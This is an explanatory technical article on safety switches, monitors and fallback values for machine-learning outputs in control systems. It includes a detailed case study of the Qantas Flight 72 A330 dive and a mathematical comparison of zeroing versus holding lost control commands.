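# Safety switches and fallback values for machine-learning outputs in control systems

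## What a safety switch does and what it assumes

A safety switch sits between a machine-learning model and the equipment the model controls. A monitor checks each of the model's outputs. The switch passes on the outputs that the monitor accepts and replaces those it rejects with a value that engineers chose in advance, the last accepted output, or the output of conventional software. Engineers want such a switch because a learned model gets its behaviour from example data instead of rules that a programmer wrote, so nobody can work out in advance every case in which it will go wrong. In a vehicle or a chemical plant, an error can injure someone before anyone has time to step in.

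*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys ways for engineers to show that a model is safe enough for its intended use. One paragraph of it describes the safety switch and its two assumptions, that a check can detect a bad output and that something else can replace it.

### The control loop and the model's place in it

A control loop has four parts: a sensor, a controller, an actuator and the system under control. In central heating, the sensor is a thermometer in the living room. The controller compares the thermometer's reading with the 20 °C the residents have set and calculates how hot the water in the radiators should be. The boiler, the actuator, heats the water to that temperature. The house, the system under control, warms up or cools down, the thermometer registers the change, and the loop repeats.

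A learned model can be used here for perception, prediction or control. It can infer from a motion sensor's raw signal that two people are at home, estimate how much the sun will warm the south-facing rooms this afternoon, or read the temperatures and output a water temperature. Large systems contain many models. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on combining machine learning with safety engineering, shows a typical self-driving car with eight computer-vision components in its perception subsystem alone, and developers can also train the planning and control modules.

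How easily a switch can replace a model's output depends on the model's job. If the monitor rejects a water temperature, the switch can substitute another water temperature. A perception is harder to replace. If the monitor rejects "nobody is at home", the switch still has to send the controller some value for who is at home, and no value is neutral.

### Two assumptions

Ashmore and colleagues do not think developers can reasonably expect a learned model to be as reliable as conventional hardware or software. The rest of the system therefore has to tolerate an occasional incorrect output by detecting it and substituting a suitable value so that processing can continue. The survey lists three sources for that value: a conventional fallback, which is a component developed and verified by traditional techniques; a fixed "safe" value; and the model's own "last-good" output.

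According to the survey, the switch assumes that "an invalid output can be detected" and that "a substitute, potentially suboptimal, output can be provided".

The first assumption equates incorrect outputs with invalid ones. The system has to tolerate *incorrect* outputs, but the switch responds to *invalid* ones, meaning outputs that the monitor rejects. For example, a water temperature of 30 °C on a freezing night is incorrect, but a monitor that rejects only impossible temperatures will accept it, which is a missed error. If the monitor rejects a correct output, that is a false alarm. The assumption holds only to the extent that the monitor keeps both missed errors and false alarms rare.

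The second assumption requires a substitute, which can be worse than what a working model would have produced. How much worse, and for how long, depends on the controlled system. Nobody will notice if a house runs on slightly cool water for an hour, but they will if it does so for a week in January. The word "occasional" also matters, since a substitute that is harmless for one output may do damage if the model stays wrong for a hundred.

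### The switch as an algorithm

The survey leaves the timing open. A working switch needs a rule for how long it may go on repeating an old value (the hold time) and a rule for when the model gets control back (the return rule). With those added, the switch does the following each time the model produces an output:

1. Read the output and run the monitor on it.
2. If the monitor accepts the output and the model is in control, pass the output on, store it as the last-good value, and reset the clock to zero.
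3. If the monitor rejects the output, take control away from the model and send the substitute. The clock keeps running. If the substitute is the last-good value and the clock has passed the hold time, send the fixed safe value instead.
4. If the monitor accepts the output but the model has lost control, apply the return rule. If the output satisfies the rule, give control back and proceed as in step 2. Otherwise keep sending the substitute, as in step 3.

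In step 4, the stored value stays frozen until the model is back in control. Otherwise, the return rule would be pointless when the fallback is the last good value, because the switch would store the first acceptable output and send it immediately.

Suppose a learned controller sets the water temperature of a central heating system every half hour. During the evening, the outside temperature starts at 0 °C and falls by one degree every half hour. The monitor accepts anything from 25 to 60 °C. The fixed safe value is 45 °C, the hold time is one hour, and the return rule requires two acceptable outputs in a row. The conventional fallback sets the water to 50 °C when it is 0 °C outside and adds one degree for each degree below that. The model's third and fourth outputs are nonsense.

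| Output | Model (°C) | Monitor | Sent with fixed safe value | Sent with last-good value | Sent with conventional fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | accepts | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 49 | accepts | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 3 | 95 | rejects | 45 | 49 | 52 |
| 4 | 0 | rejects | 45 | 49 | 53 |
| 5 | 52 | accepts, first in a row | 45 | 45 (hold time over) | 54 |
| 6 | 53 | accepts, second in a row | 53 | 53 | 53 |

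All three versions keep the 95 °C water out of the radiators. With the fixed safe value, the water runs too cool for three half hours, then jumps by eight degrees when the switch returns to the model. The last good value is close to right at first, because a house changes slowly, but it becomes more out of date with each step until the hold time expires. The conventional fallback follows the weather but runs a couple of degrees hotter than the model would have, which wastes some gas. The switch withheld the fifth output even though it was fine, because the return rule prevents a model that alternates between good and bad outputs from regaining control at its first plausible one.

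If the second output is 30 instead of 49, it falls inside the accepted range, so the switch lets it through and the house gets lukewarm water for half an hour, whichever substitute the designers chose. If they chose the last good value, the switch also stores the 30 and repeats it for outputs 3 and 4, so one missed error affects the water for an hour and a half. The fixed safe value and the formula do not carry the monitor's mistakes forward in this way.

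The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. At −15 °C the right water temperature might be 65 °C, which this monitor rejects. A switch with a fixed safe value would then send 45 °C on the coldest night of the year, whereas the formula would give 65 °C and do no harm.

Conventional software can fail at the same time as the model it replaces, a weakness the table doesn't show. The formula needs the outside temperature, and the model very likely does too, so if the outside thermometer breaks, the model's output and its replacement may both be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots and other physical systems, warns more generally that a shared failure in sensing, in a model or in timing can invalidate both the decision to permit an action and the fallback for it. The survey therefore calls for testing the safeguards together as well as individually.

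### What a monitor can look at

The range check in the example tests only the output. Ashmore and colleagues list four things a monitor can check, and the output is the last on the list.

A safety switch can monitor the model's inputs. An outside temperature reading of 80 °C, for example, means the thermometer is broken. The switch can also monitor the environment to check whether it still matches what the developers assumed in training. A model trained on one house has little relevant training data once the owners have knocked down a wall. Monitoring the model's internals helps against single event upsets, in which something in the surroundings, such as a stray particle, changes the state of a microchip. Finally, the switch can monitor the output, an arrangement that the survey traces to the traditional safety practice of pairing a less reliable component with a highly reliable monitor.

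Output checks are easy to run, but someone has to specify what a correct output looks like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines which error-detection methods in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, still work when the component is a learned model. Range checks carry over unchanged. Plausibility checks and external monitors need at least a partial specification and can catch only errors that violate it. The paper's running example is a pedestrian detector. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is why a model is trained for the task, but it is easy to specify that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. A monitor with that rule will reject a ten-foot pedestrian but accept a dustbin that the model has mistaken for one.

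A switch can instead monitor the model's inputs, so that nobody has to define a correct output. This monitoring usually checks for distribution shift, a difference between the data the model receives in operation and the data it was trained on. Most methods need many inputs to detect a shift, but a switch has to act on the next output. Ashmore and colleagues mention a technique that works on individual inputs, but they still list timely detection as an open problem, especially for high-dimensional data such as images.

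According to the National Academies, the problem is hard to solve because a neural network learns only the features its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar kinds in some other respect, the network's internal representation of it may look ordinary, and a detector that compares representations will miss it. Developers can hold back some known novelties and test the detector on them, but they cannot check before deployment whether these resemble the novelties the system will meet later. A good test result for this kind of monitor therefore supports the switch's first assumption only if that resemblance holds.

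A model might also output a measure of confidence with each result. The 2019 survey also listed finding a suitable measure as an open challenge, and later experiments have measured how many errors monitors based on confidence catch.

Every monitor needs a threshold, whatever it measures, and a stricter threshold misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Ashmore and colleagues warn that a monitor strict enough to protect the system may restrict the model so much that there is no longer any benefit in using the model. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which applies operations research to autonomous AI systems, also includes detection delay and the workload of the people who review alarms in this trade-off.

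A correct detection can still come too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, therefore requires a response deadline for each monitored condition, along with the assumption at stake, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, and the authority responsible for resolving the event. The framework also treats frequent activation of a safety filter as a warning, even if each activation went well, because it can mean that safety margins are shrinking. It adds that monitors themselves can fail by relying on stale information, using wrong thresholds, or raising more alerts than people can handle.

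### Running the model again, or running several

Two other designs in the survey resemble the switch. In one, a monitor rejects an output and the system runs the model again. A model with some randomness may give a better output for the same input, but a deterministic model needs a different input, such as the next thermometer reading. This design needs no substitute value, so it avoids the second assumption as long as a later attempt succeeds. It still relies on the first assumption, and rerunning the model takes time, which is acceptable in a heating system but may not be in a braking system.

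The other design uses several models and no monitor. Each model computes an output, and a component called an aggregator combines the outputs into one, for instance by majority vote. Ashmore and colleagues compare this design to n-version programming, an older technique in which several teams independently write the same program in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake.

The benefit of voting depends on that independence. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong on one input in a hundred. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together on about three inputs in ten thousand, so the vote cuts the error rate by a factor of more than thirty. If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote is still wrong one time in a hundred. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same inputs. If the data contain no pedestrians in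 wheelchairs, for example, each model has the same gap, and a unanimous vote is weak evidence even though it looks strong. According to the survey, how much independence models can have when they share training data is an open question.

Salay and Czarnecki were more hopeful about this design. They describe a pedestrian classifier that trains several types of model "with the same data" and lets them vote. They also note that designers can vary the training data as well as the type of model. Given the doubt about shared data, varying the data looks more worthwhile.

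### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what the system can safely do after a fault. A fail-safe system has a safe state and can reach it. Central heating is close to this, because for some hours after the boiler is switched off, the worst result is a cold house. Salay and Czarnecki describe a corresponding design for vehicles, in which a monitor developed to strict requirements detects an error, disables the function and moves the system to its safe state. For such a system, a fixed safe value, often "off" or "stop", may be a sufficient substitute.

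A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault. An airliner at cruising altitude, for example, has no safe "off" state. In such a system, a fixed value is at best a stopgap, and the last good value can be used only until its hold time expires. The system therefore needs a substitute that can do the job. This can be a second channel running alongside the first, or a conventional fallback, as in the Simplex architecture, where a simpler, trusted controller takes over from a more complex one.

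Ashmore and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing how to update a model. One option is to put the system into a safe state during the update. For a self-driving car, they suggest that it be stationary and empty, with the parking brake on and the doors locked. The other option is to run two identical channels and keep one live while engineers update the other. Identical channels work for updates and hardware faults, but they don't protect against wrong outputs, because two copies of a deterministic model will make the same error on the same input.

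Even a genuine safe state may depend on certain conditions. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that has to interrupt a movement while carrying a mug. Setting the mug down is a sensible fallback if the robot can reach a suitable surface. The task is still unfinished afterwards, and the system has to check whether it can propose another action or needs help.

A switch that can only accept or replace a model's output also leaves out some milder responses. The National Academies give the example of a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let the system recognise the object. Neither the model's ordinary output nor a full stop would produce this response.

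### Hold and preset settings in industrial controllers

Two of the three substitutes were standard in factories long before the 2019 survey. Rockwell Automation's *1769-OF2 Compact I/O Analog Modules User Manual* (2005) lists "Hold Last State" as one of two options for an output when the controlling processor faults. In the company's current instructions, *Configure output states on a analog output module*, the alternative is a user-defined value, and the output can move to it gradually instead of jumping.

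The same choice exists for measurements entering a controller. Siemens' *PCS 7 Standard Library V71* (2009) describes a software block that reads counters and has two settings, "Substitute value" and "Hold last value". When a reading is invalid, the block outputs a preset value under the first setting and the last valid reading under the second. If the engineer turns on both settings or neither, the block outputs the invalid reading. In each case it attaches a quality code that distinguishes a fresh measurement from a held or preset one. The survey's version of the switch has no such label, so a controller receiving its output could treat a stale value as new.

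A 2015 Siemens document on valve positioners, devices that set how far a valve opens, describes an option to keep the last known setpoint after communication fails and a separate setting for how long after the failure the valve moves to its safety position. Together, these settings do most of what a hold time must do. The PCS 7 library also includes a "bumpless transfer" from manual to automatic control, in which the automatic value tracks the manual one before the switch. This prevents a sudden step like the eight-degree jump in the heating example.

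In these products the trigger is nearly always a fault that the equipment can report, such as a dead channel, a lost connection or a stopped processor. Such faults are comparatively easy to detect, so the engineer can concentrate on choosing the substitute. A learned model usually reports no fault when it is wrong. Its output still arrives on time, in the normal format and over a working connection, so a designer who reuses the old settings with a model has to add a way to detect wrong outputs.

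Even when a fault is reported, it can be hard to tell how old a held value is. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging data between industrial devices, defines a status code for a value that was good when communication failed. According to its *Data Access status codes*, it is uncertain whether such a value is still current, and the time it was last verified "is no longer available". A receiver can enforce a hold time on that value only if it has tracked the time itself.

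## Qantas Flight 72: holding the last valid reading for 1.2 seconds

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, went into a brief dive that injured more than a hundred people. When a certain sensor reading looked wrong, the computers controlling the aircraft used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, and the way this hold ended caused the dive. The computers ran conventional software, not machine learning. The case is useful here because the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), a government agency, investigated it for three years and documented the failure in detail in *In-flight upset* (2011).

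The A330's switch acted on a measurement entering the controller, whereas the one in the heating example acted on a command leaving it. Both had a monitor, a substitute, a hold time and a return rule, and on the A330 the return rule failed.

### How the A330 checked its angle of attack

The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A330's flight control computers push the nose down when the angle is too high, and the pilots cannot control the pitch while that command lasts. A falsely high reading can therefore put the aircraft into a dive when it is not close to stalling.

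Three air data inertial reference units turn raw sensor signals into airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other quantities. For most of these, the computers used the median of the three units' values, so a single wild value had no influence. The median didn't suit angle of attack, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can be wrong by similar amounts, which makes the median wrong even if sensor 1 is correct. The computers instead averaged the values from units 1 and 2, one from each side, and used unit 3 for comparison.

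An average lets a wild value through at half strength, so the software also needed a monitor. Simplified from the ATSB's account, it worked like this, with a check of the three values 25 times a second:

1. Compare each unit's value with the median of the three.
2. If the values agree, average units 1 and 2, limit how fast the result may change, and use it.
3. If unit 1 or unit 2 differs from the median by more than a threshold, ignore both and use the last valid result for 1.2 seconds.
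4. If any unit differs from the median for more than one second, reject its air data for the rest of the flight. If that unit is 1 or 2, unit 3 takes its place in the average once the hold is over.
5. When the 1.2 seconds are up, average the current values and use the result for one cycle, without comparing the units and without limiting the change. Then go back to normal operation.

Step 5 makes sense if every fault is either lasting or brief. A lasting fault gets its unit rejected after one second, 0.2 seconds before the hold ends. A brief fault has passed by the time the hold ends. Either way, the next average should be sound.

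Airbus told the investigators that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could rely on a stored angle during dynamic manoeuvres. The software therefore had to take a current value before it could start another hold.

### How the second spike got through

The rule failed when one unit produced two short spikes and the second was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation, and the timeline below uses its figures.

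| Time since first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle used | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averaged units 1 and 2 |
| 0 s | first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) | Found unit 1 out of line and started the hold |
| Under 1 s | back to normal | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) | Kept unit 1, because the spike was too short for rejection |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° | Ended the hold and accepted the new average unchecked |
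| 1.2 to about 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Went on averaging, with no new hold |
| After about 1.6 s | back to normal | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° | Limited how fast the angle could change |

Comparing the reading with unit 3's at 1.2 seconds would have exposed the spike. The software skipped the limit on the rate of change, meant to keep out sudden errors, when the angle jumped from 2.3° to 26°, then applied it when the angle should have dropped back. The slower return kept the nose-down command active for about 1.8 seconds, although the spike had outlasted the hold by only about 0.4 seconds.

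### The flight

Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending brief wrong values among its correct ones. The ATSB thinks the unit's processor was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. According to Flight Safety Australia's later account, *Beast in the machine*, the unit mixed up altitude and angle of attack. Its built-in tests could not detect this kind of error, so it transmitted the wrong values as valid data. The investigators never established what triggered the fault.

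The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took manual control amid false warnings that the aircraft was both stalling and flying too fast. At 12:42:27 the nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed at 12:45:08, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

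The A330 has three primary flight control computers. After the first dive, their internal checks removed computer 1 from control of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down. Computer 2, which was controlling them when the second dive began, ran the same software and so had the same faulty return rule. Airbus could reproduce the second dive only with at least four spikes and two holds in succession.

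### A rare failure of an effective algorithm

There is good evidence for the ATSB's description of the algorithm as "very effective". It could handle a sudden lasting error, a steady drift, a single spike and most patterns of several spikes. The flight recorder sampled the angle of attack only once a second, yet it captured at least 42 spikes on Flight 72. The computers filtered out almost all the spikes that unit 1 sent. The same unit had developed the same fault on the same aircraft in September 2006. False stall warnings lasted half an hour on that flight, with no reported effect on the flight path.

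Airbus A330s and A340s, which shared the algorithm, had flown over 28 million hours by the end of 2009, and this was the only known dive it had caused. European certification rules class failures by their effects. A "hazardous" failure, such as one that can seriously injure or kill a relatively small proportion of the people on board, should have a probability no higher than about one in ten million per flight hour. One event in 28 million hours is within that limit.

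The ATSB also argues that the outcome was close to the worst possible, because the elevator command was nearly the largest the two automatic corrections could produce together. An angle above 30° would have switched one of them off, and neither would have pushed the nose down when the aircraft was near the ground.

The argument about severity is stronger than the one about frequency, because one event is weak evidence about a rate. If the true rate had been exactly at the limit, 28 million hours would have produced 2.8 such dives on average, but the chance of seeing one or none would still have been about 23%. The record is therefore consistent with the limit but doesn't show that the design met it. Airbus had also set a stricter target for this failure, less than one in a billion flight hours, and the observed rate was about 36 times that.

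### Why reviews and tests missed it

Airbus started with the algorithm from its smaller A320, which had no hold. During a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, units 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the software rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to prevent this, adding the 1.2-second hold and its return rule. Mike Walker, who led the ATSB investigation, later told Flight Safety Australia that "increasing the complexity of your design can increase the risk".

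Airbus's safety assessment listed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, caused by a falsely high angle of attack, and classed it as hazardous. But it found that this could happen only if two units were wrong at the same time, and calculated that this would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could cope with any failure of one unit.

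That conclusion rested on what Airbus knew about the equipment. The manufacturer's analysis of how the unit could fail did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew from experience that spikes occurred on many flights, but never more than a very small number per flight.

Testing was unlikely to fill this gap. Engineers checked that the new algorithm handled the situation from the test flight and that the change had not broken anything else. They could not try every pattern of inputs and had no reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The certifying authority probably never discussed the change with Airbus, since it would normally have seen only the final design.

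The ATSB thinks Airbus would probably have found the problem by working out what every type of input would do in each of the algorithm's modes, and especially during the transitions between them. This would be a huge task for a whole flight control system, but the ATSB considers it easier to justify for a change to one small part. The investigators could not determine how much of this analysis Airbus had done in 1991 and 1992.

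### What Airbus changed

Each unit has an inertial half, which measures the aircraft's motion, and an air data half, which supplies the angle of attack. On Flight 72 the inertial half reported a fault within seconds, but the air data half kept sending data to the flight control computers. Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a new procedure for pilots to switch off both halves if the inertial half reported a fault. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault on 27 December 2008, the crew shut down the air data half after 28 seconds, and the fault did not affect the flight controls.

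Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold in new software, according to *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the ATSB page that tracks the response to the safety issue. The computers still average the values from units 1 and 2, but with additional checks that the three units agree. They also monitor each unit's angle of attack for oscillation and, if they detect it, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Qantas had an interim version of the software on all its A330s by November 2009.

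### Lessons for the hold time and the return rule

Whoever sets a hold time also has to decide what happens when it runs out. Airbus did not want the aircraft to use old or bad data. With a repeating fault, that can be impossible to avoid, because the stored reading may be too old and the current one wrong. In that case, the software used the current reading.

A return rule that checked the new reading would have kept the spike out, but the software would then have needed another value to send. A fixed safe value is a poor choice for angle of attack, since a constant low angle would disable the stall protection just when a real stall was approaching. Averaging units 2 and 3 would have been better. The software already did this whenever it had rejected unit 1 for good, and it could have done so for a second or two while unit 1 was in doubt. This would have brought back the weakness in sideways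 flight, but only briefly. The ATSB mentions other features that could have prevented or reduced the dive, such as checking each reading against a plausible range or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch.

The return rule matters more when faults repeat. If a unit produces one spike in a whole flight, there is practically no chance that another will be present when the hold ends. On Flight 72, the recorder captured 29 spikes of 50.6° in about twelve minutes, or roughly one in every 25 samples. If they came at random, about one hold in 25 would have ended during a spike, making at least one such coincidence likely within minutes.

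A learned model is likely to repeat a fault because its successive inputs are often nearly identical. A vision model that misreads a lorry in one camera frame, for example, will probably misread it in the next few. If the last good value is held only long enough to cover one bad frame, it may expire while the model's output is still wrong. A switch that then accepts the next output without checking it will pass the error on.

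Repeated failures are also evidence that the source is faulty. The A330's rule for rejecting a unit measured only how long a single deviation lasted, so a unit could fail briefly dozens of times without being rejected. A monitor can instead count failures over a longer period, much as the new software checks for oscillation. It can also use other signs of trouble, just as the pilots' procedure treats a fault in one half of a unit as a reason to distrust the other half.

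An earlier accident shows the danger of using a source again after it has failed. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur pitched up without a command from its pilots. Johnson and Holloway's *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* discusses the ATSB's finding that the software had accepted data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The equipment differed in manufacturer and design from that on Flight 72, and the ATSB regards the two accidents as unrelated.

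Permanently rejecting a source can also do harm, as it did on the 1991 test flight, when the software rejected the only correct unit. Even when the rejection is justified, only two units remain, and if they later disagree, there is no third to show which is wrong. A designer therefore has to weigh the harm a faulty source could do if it were readmitted against how well the system can manage without it. The A330 could fly on two units, so permanently rejecting unit 1 after a handful of spikes would have done little harm.

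## Lost control commands: when zero beats the last value

When a controller's command fails to reach the actuator, for example because a wireless link drops it, the actuator can apply zero, a fixed safe value, or repeat the previous command, a last-good value. Repeating seems better because the right command now is probably close to the right command a moment ago. Airbus relied on the same idea when it had the A330 hold a sensor reading for 1.2 seconds.

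Luca Schenato's *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (2009) mathematically compares replacing a lost command with zero and repeating the last command received. Schenato found that neither method is always better, but that zero is always better in the simplest case. Until then, researchers had used zero mainly because it simplified their equations.

### The model

A single number, x(k), describes how far the system is from its target at step k. The next deviation is

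x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k)

where u(k) is the command the actuator applies. If a is greater than 1, the deviation grows when nobody acts, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a hand. With a = 1.2 it grows by 20% per step.

The controller measures x(k), multiplies it by a fixed gain, and sends the result as a command. The link loses each command with probability v, independently of earlier losses. The objective to minimize is the sum, over all future steps, of the squared deviation plus a weight times the square of the command actually applied. A high weight penalizes control effort more heavily, which suits systems where each correction burns fuel.

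The system starts at x = 1 with the actuator at zero. Each substitute gets the gain that minimises its own expected cost, so the comparison is between two well-tuned systems.

### Free control effort

Suppose first that effort costs nothing. With zero as the substitute, the best gain is −a, because a delivered command then cancels the deviation completely and the system stays at its target. A lost command multiplies the deviation by a and its square by a². The deviation is still there after k steps only if the link has lost all k commands, which has probability vᵏ. The expected cost is therefore

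1 + va² + (va²)² + … = 1/(1 − va²)

provided that va² is less than 1. For a = 1.2 and v = 0.5, va² is 0.72 and the cost is about 3.57. The best gain doesn't depend on v, so an engineer can use it without knowing the loss rate.

Holding is harder to analyse because the future depends on two numbers, the deviation x and the command p that the actuator applied last. The expected cost from any such position has the form Fx² + 2Gxp + Hp². It must equal the cost of the present step, x², plus the expected cost from the next position. After a loss, the next deviation is ax + p and p stays in place. After a delivery, the next deviation is ax + u, the new command u replaces p, and the controller has chosen the best u. Matching the terms on both sides gives three equations:

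- from the terms in xp: G = va(F + G)
- from the terms in p²: H = v(F + 2G + H)
- from the terms in x²: F = 1 + a²F − (1 − v)a²(F + G)²/(F + 2G + H)

The first two express G and H through F. Putting them into the third gives

F = (1 − v²a²)/(1 − va²)²

which is the whole cost, since x starts at 1 and p at 0. The best gain is −(1 − v)a/(1 + va). For a = 1.2 and v = 0.5, the cost is about 8.16 and the gain −0.375.

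In this example, holding the last value therefore gives more than twice the control cost of applying zero. The gap between the two formulas is v(1 − v)a²/(1 − va²)², which is positive at every loss rate at which the system can be kept stable. In an earlier conference version, *To zero or to hold control inputs in lossy networked control systems?* (2007), Schenato also averaged 10,000 simulated runs for each of a range of gains at v = 0.5, and the results agreed with the formulas.

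The model has no disturbances, so one delivered command ends the problem for good. This does not bias the comparison toward zero, because the ranking stays the same when small random disturbances, independent from step to step, are added. The average cost per step is then the same formula multiplied by the variance of the disturbance.

### Overshoot, step by step

The table shows how the deviation changes when the link delivers the first command, loses the next two, and delivers the rest. The middle column shows the effect of holding the last command without retuning the gain.

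| Step | Command | Zero, gain −1.2 | Hold, gain −1.2 | Hold, gain −0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | arrives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | lost | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2 | lost | 0 | −1.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | arrives | 0 | −2.64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | arrives | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sum of squares | | 1 | 9.41 | 2.34 |

The command −1.2 at step 0 removes the whole deviation. Repeating it at step 1 pushes the system to the other side of the target, and repeating it at step 2 pushes it further. The smaller gain avoids this by correcting only part of the deviation. When half the commands are lost, each delivered command acts for two steps on average, so a cautious controller sends one that will do little harm if it stays in place. This makes recovery slow even when the link works. Even with the smaller gain, the deviation would have reached −0.30 by step 5 if the link had also lost the commands at steps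 3 and 4.

The middle column may matter most for a safety switch, because an engineer who adds one to an existing controller inherits that controller's gain. With the gain of −1.2, holding the last command becomes unstable once the link loses about a quarter of the commands. At v = 0.5, holding has an infinite expected cost, while applying zero with the same gain has an expected cost of 3.57.

### Costly effort and rare losses

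The result can reverse when control effort is penalized. The next table compares zeroing and holding at a = 1.2, with effort weights of 0 and 10. The values for a weight of 10 come from solving Schenato's general equations, because the 2009 paper's closed formula for holding in this case does not match those equations.

| Loss rate | Zero, free effort | Hold, free effort | Zero, weight 10 | Hold, weight 10 |
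|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 7.81 | 7.42 |
| 0.5 | 3.57 | 8.16 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 0.6 | 7.35 | 26.0 | 41.5 | 45.6 |

A heavy penalty on control effort makes the best controller gentler. At a loss rate of 0.1, with zero replacing lost commands, the best gain is about −0.53 instead of −1.2, so a delivered command leaves the deviation at 67% of its previous size. The next command should then be 67% of the last one. If it is lost, repeating the last command overshoots the right value by 33% of the last command, whereas zero falls short by 67%. Without a penalty on effort, the right next command was zero, so repeating the last one could only do harm.

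This gives a rule of thumb for rare losses: holding the last command works better than zero if the next correct command is likely to be more than half the last one. For a = 1.2, this condition is met once the effort weight exceeds about 1.8. When losses are frequent, long gaps between deliveries cause overshoot again. At a weight of 10, zero again works better once the loss rate reaches about 0.58.

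Both substitutes fail at the same critical loss rate, 1/a², or about 0.694 for a = 1.2. During a run of losses, the squared deviation grows by a factor of a² per step, and the run continues with probability v, so the expected cost grows without limit if va² reaches 1. The formula for holding can mislead because it still gives a positive cost, 29.7, at v = 0.75, where the system is already unstable. The 2007 paper derives the extra condition that rules such values out.

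The limit can be lower in larger systems. If one actuator must stabilize two unstable quantities that grow by factors of 1.2 and 1.1 per step, the critical loss rate when zero replaces lost commands is 1/(1.2² × 1.1²), or about 0.57.

### Missed deadlines and bursts

A command can also fail to arrive because the control software did not finish computing it in time, as happens when a learned model produces its output too late. Engineers who study missed deadlines often replace the loss probability with a hard limit, such as at most two misses in any five periods. They then check whether deviations still die out under the worst pattern the limit allows. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, instead limit the number of misses in a row and use that limit to prove stability for controllers designed without misses in mind.

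How the software handles a late computation can also change whether zero or the last value is easier to certify. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) analysed a plant typical of the process industry. When the software discarded a late computation, they could prove stability with two misses in any six periods for holding the last value, but not for applying zero. When the software let the late computation finish and used its result, they could prove stability with two misses in any five periods for applying zero, but not for holding the last value. A missing proof doesn't show that the system is unstable, so the option with the stronger guarantee doesn't necessarily behave better.

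A system may also remain stable through a burst of missed deadlines and still control badly for a long time afterwards. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems Subject to Bursts of Deadline Misses* (Vreman, Cervin and Maggio, 2021) cites a survey of practitioners in which a significant share of systems had blackouts that could last more than ten periods. The paper therefore used 133 industrial plants to measure how much control performance worsened and how long it took to settle. Choosing between zero and hold affected performance significantly more than choosing between discarding a late computation and letting it finish.

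Holding the last command makes sense if the controller has integral action, meaning that it adds up past errors and so finds the steady command the plant needs. Sending zero may be safer if the plant is unstable or accumulates its input, like a reservoir that keeps filling while the inlet is open.

A recent pendulum study fits that guide. In *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation*, Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo (2025) simulated an upright pendulum controlled over a wireless link that lost about 9% of commands, often in bursts. After each loss, the actuator multiplied its last command by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, where 0 meant applying zero and 1 meant holding the last command. The average control cost was 0.000505 with a factor of 0, 0.0054 with 0.9 and 0.52 with 1. Holding therefore had about a thousand times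 the cost of zero, even though losses were fairly rare and control effort had a weight of 10. This shows that the scalar result for heavily penalized effort doesn't apply to every plant. Much of the difference is probably because the commands that balance a pendulum have to change quickly.

However, the best factor for control cost was not the best for stability. The paper's measure of how reliably the system recovers from bursts was best at a factor of 0.921. A designer more worried about long blackouts than everyday inefficiency would choose a value between 0 and 0.921.

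The same study shows the risk of assuming that losses are independent. One controller substituted zero for lost commands and used a gain calculated for independent losses at the correct average rate. It was unstable on the bursty link, but most simulations did not reveal this. In the 99.95% of runs without the longest burst, which lasted 16 steps, it had the lowest cost of the three controllers compared.

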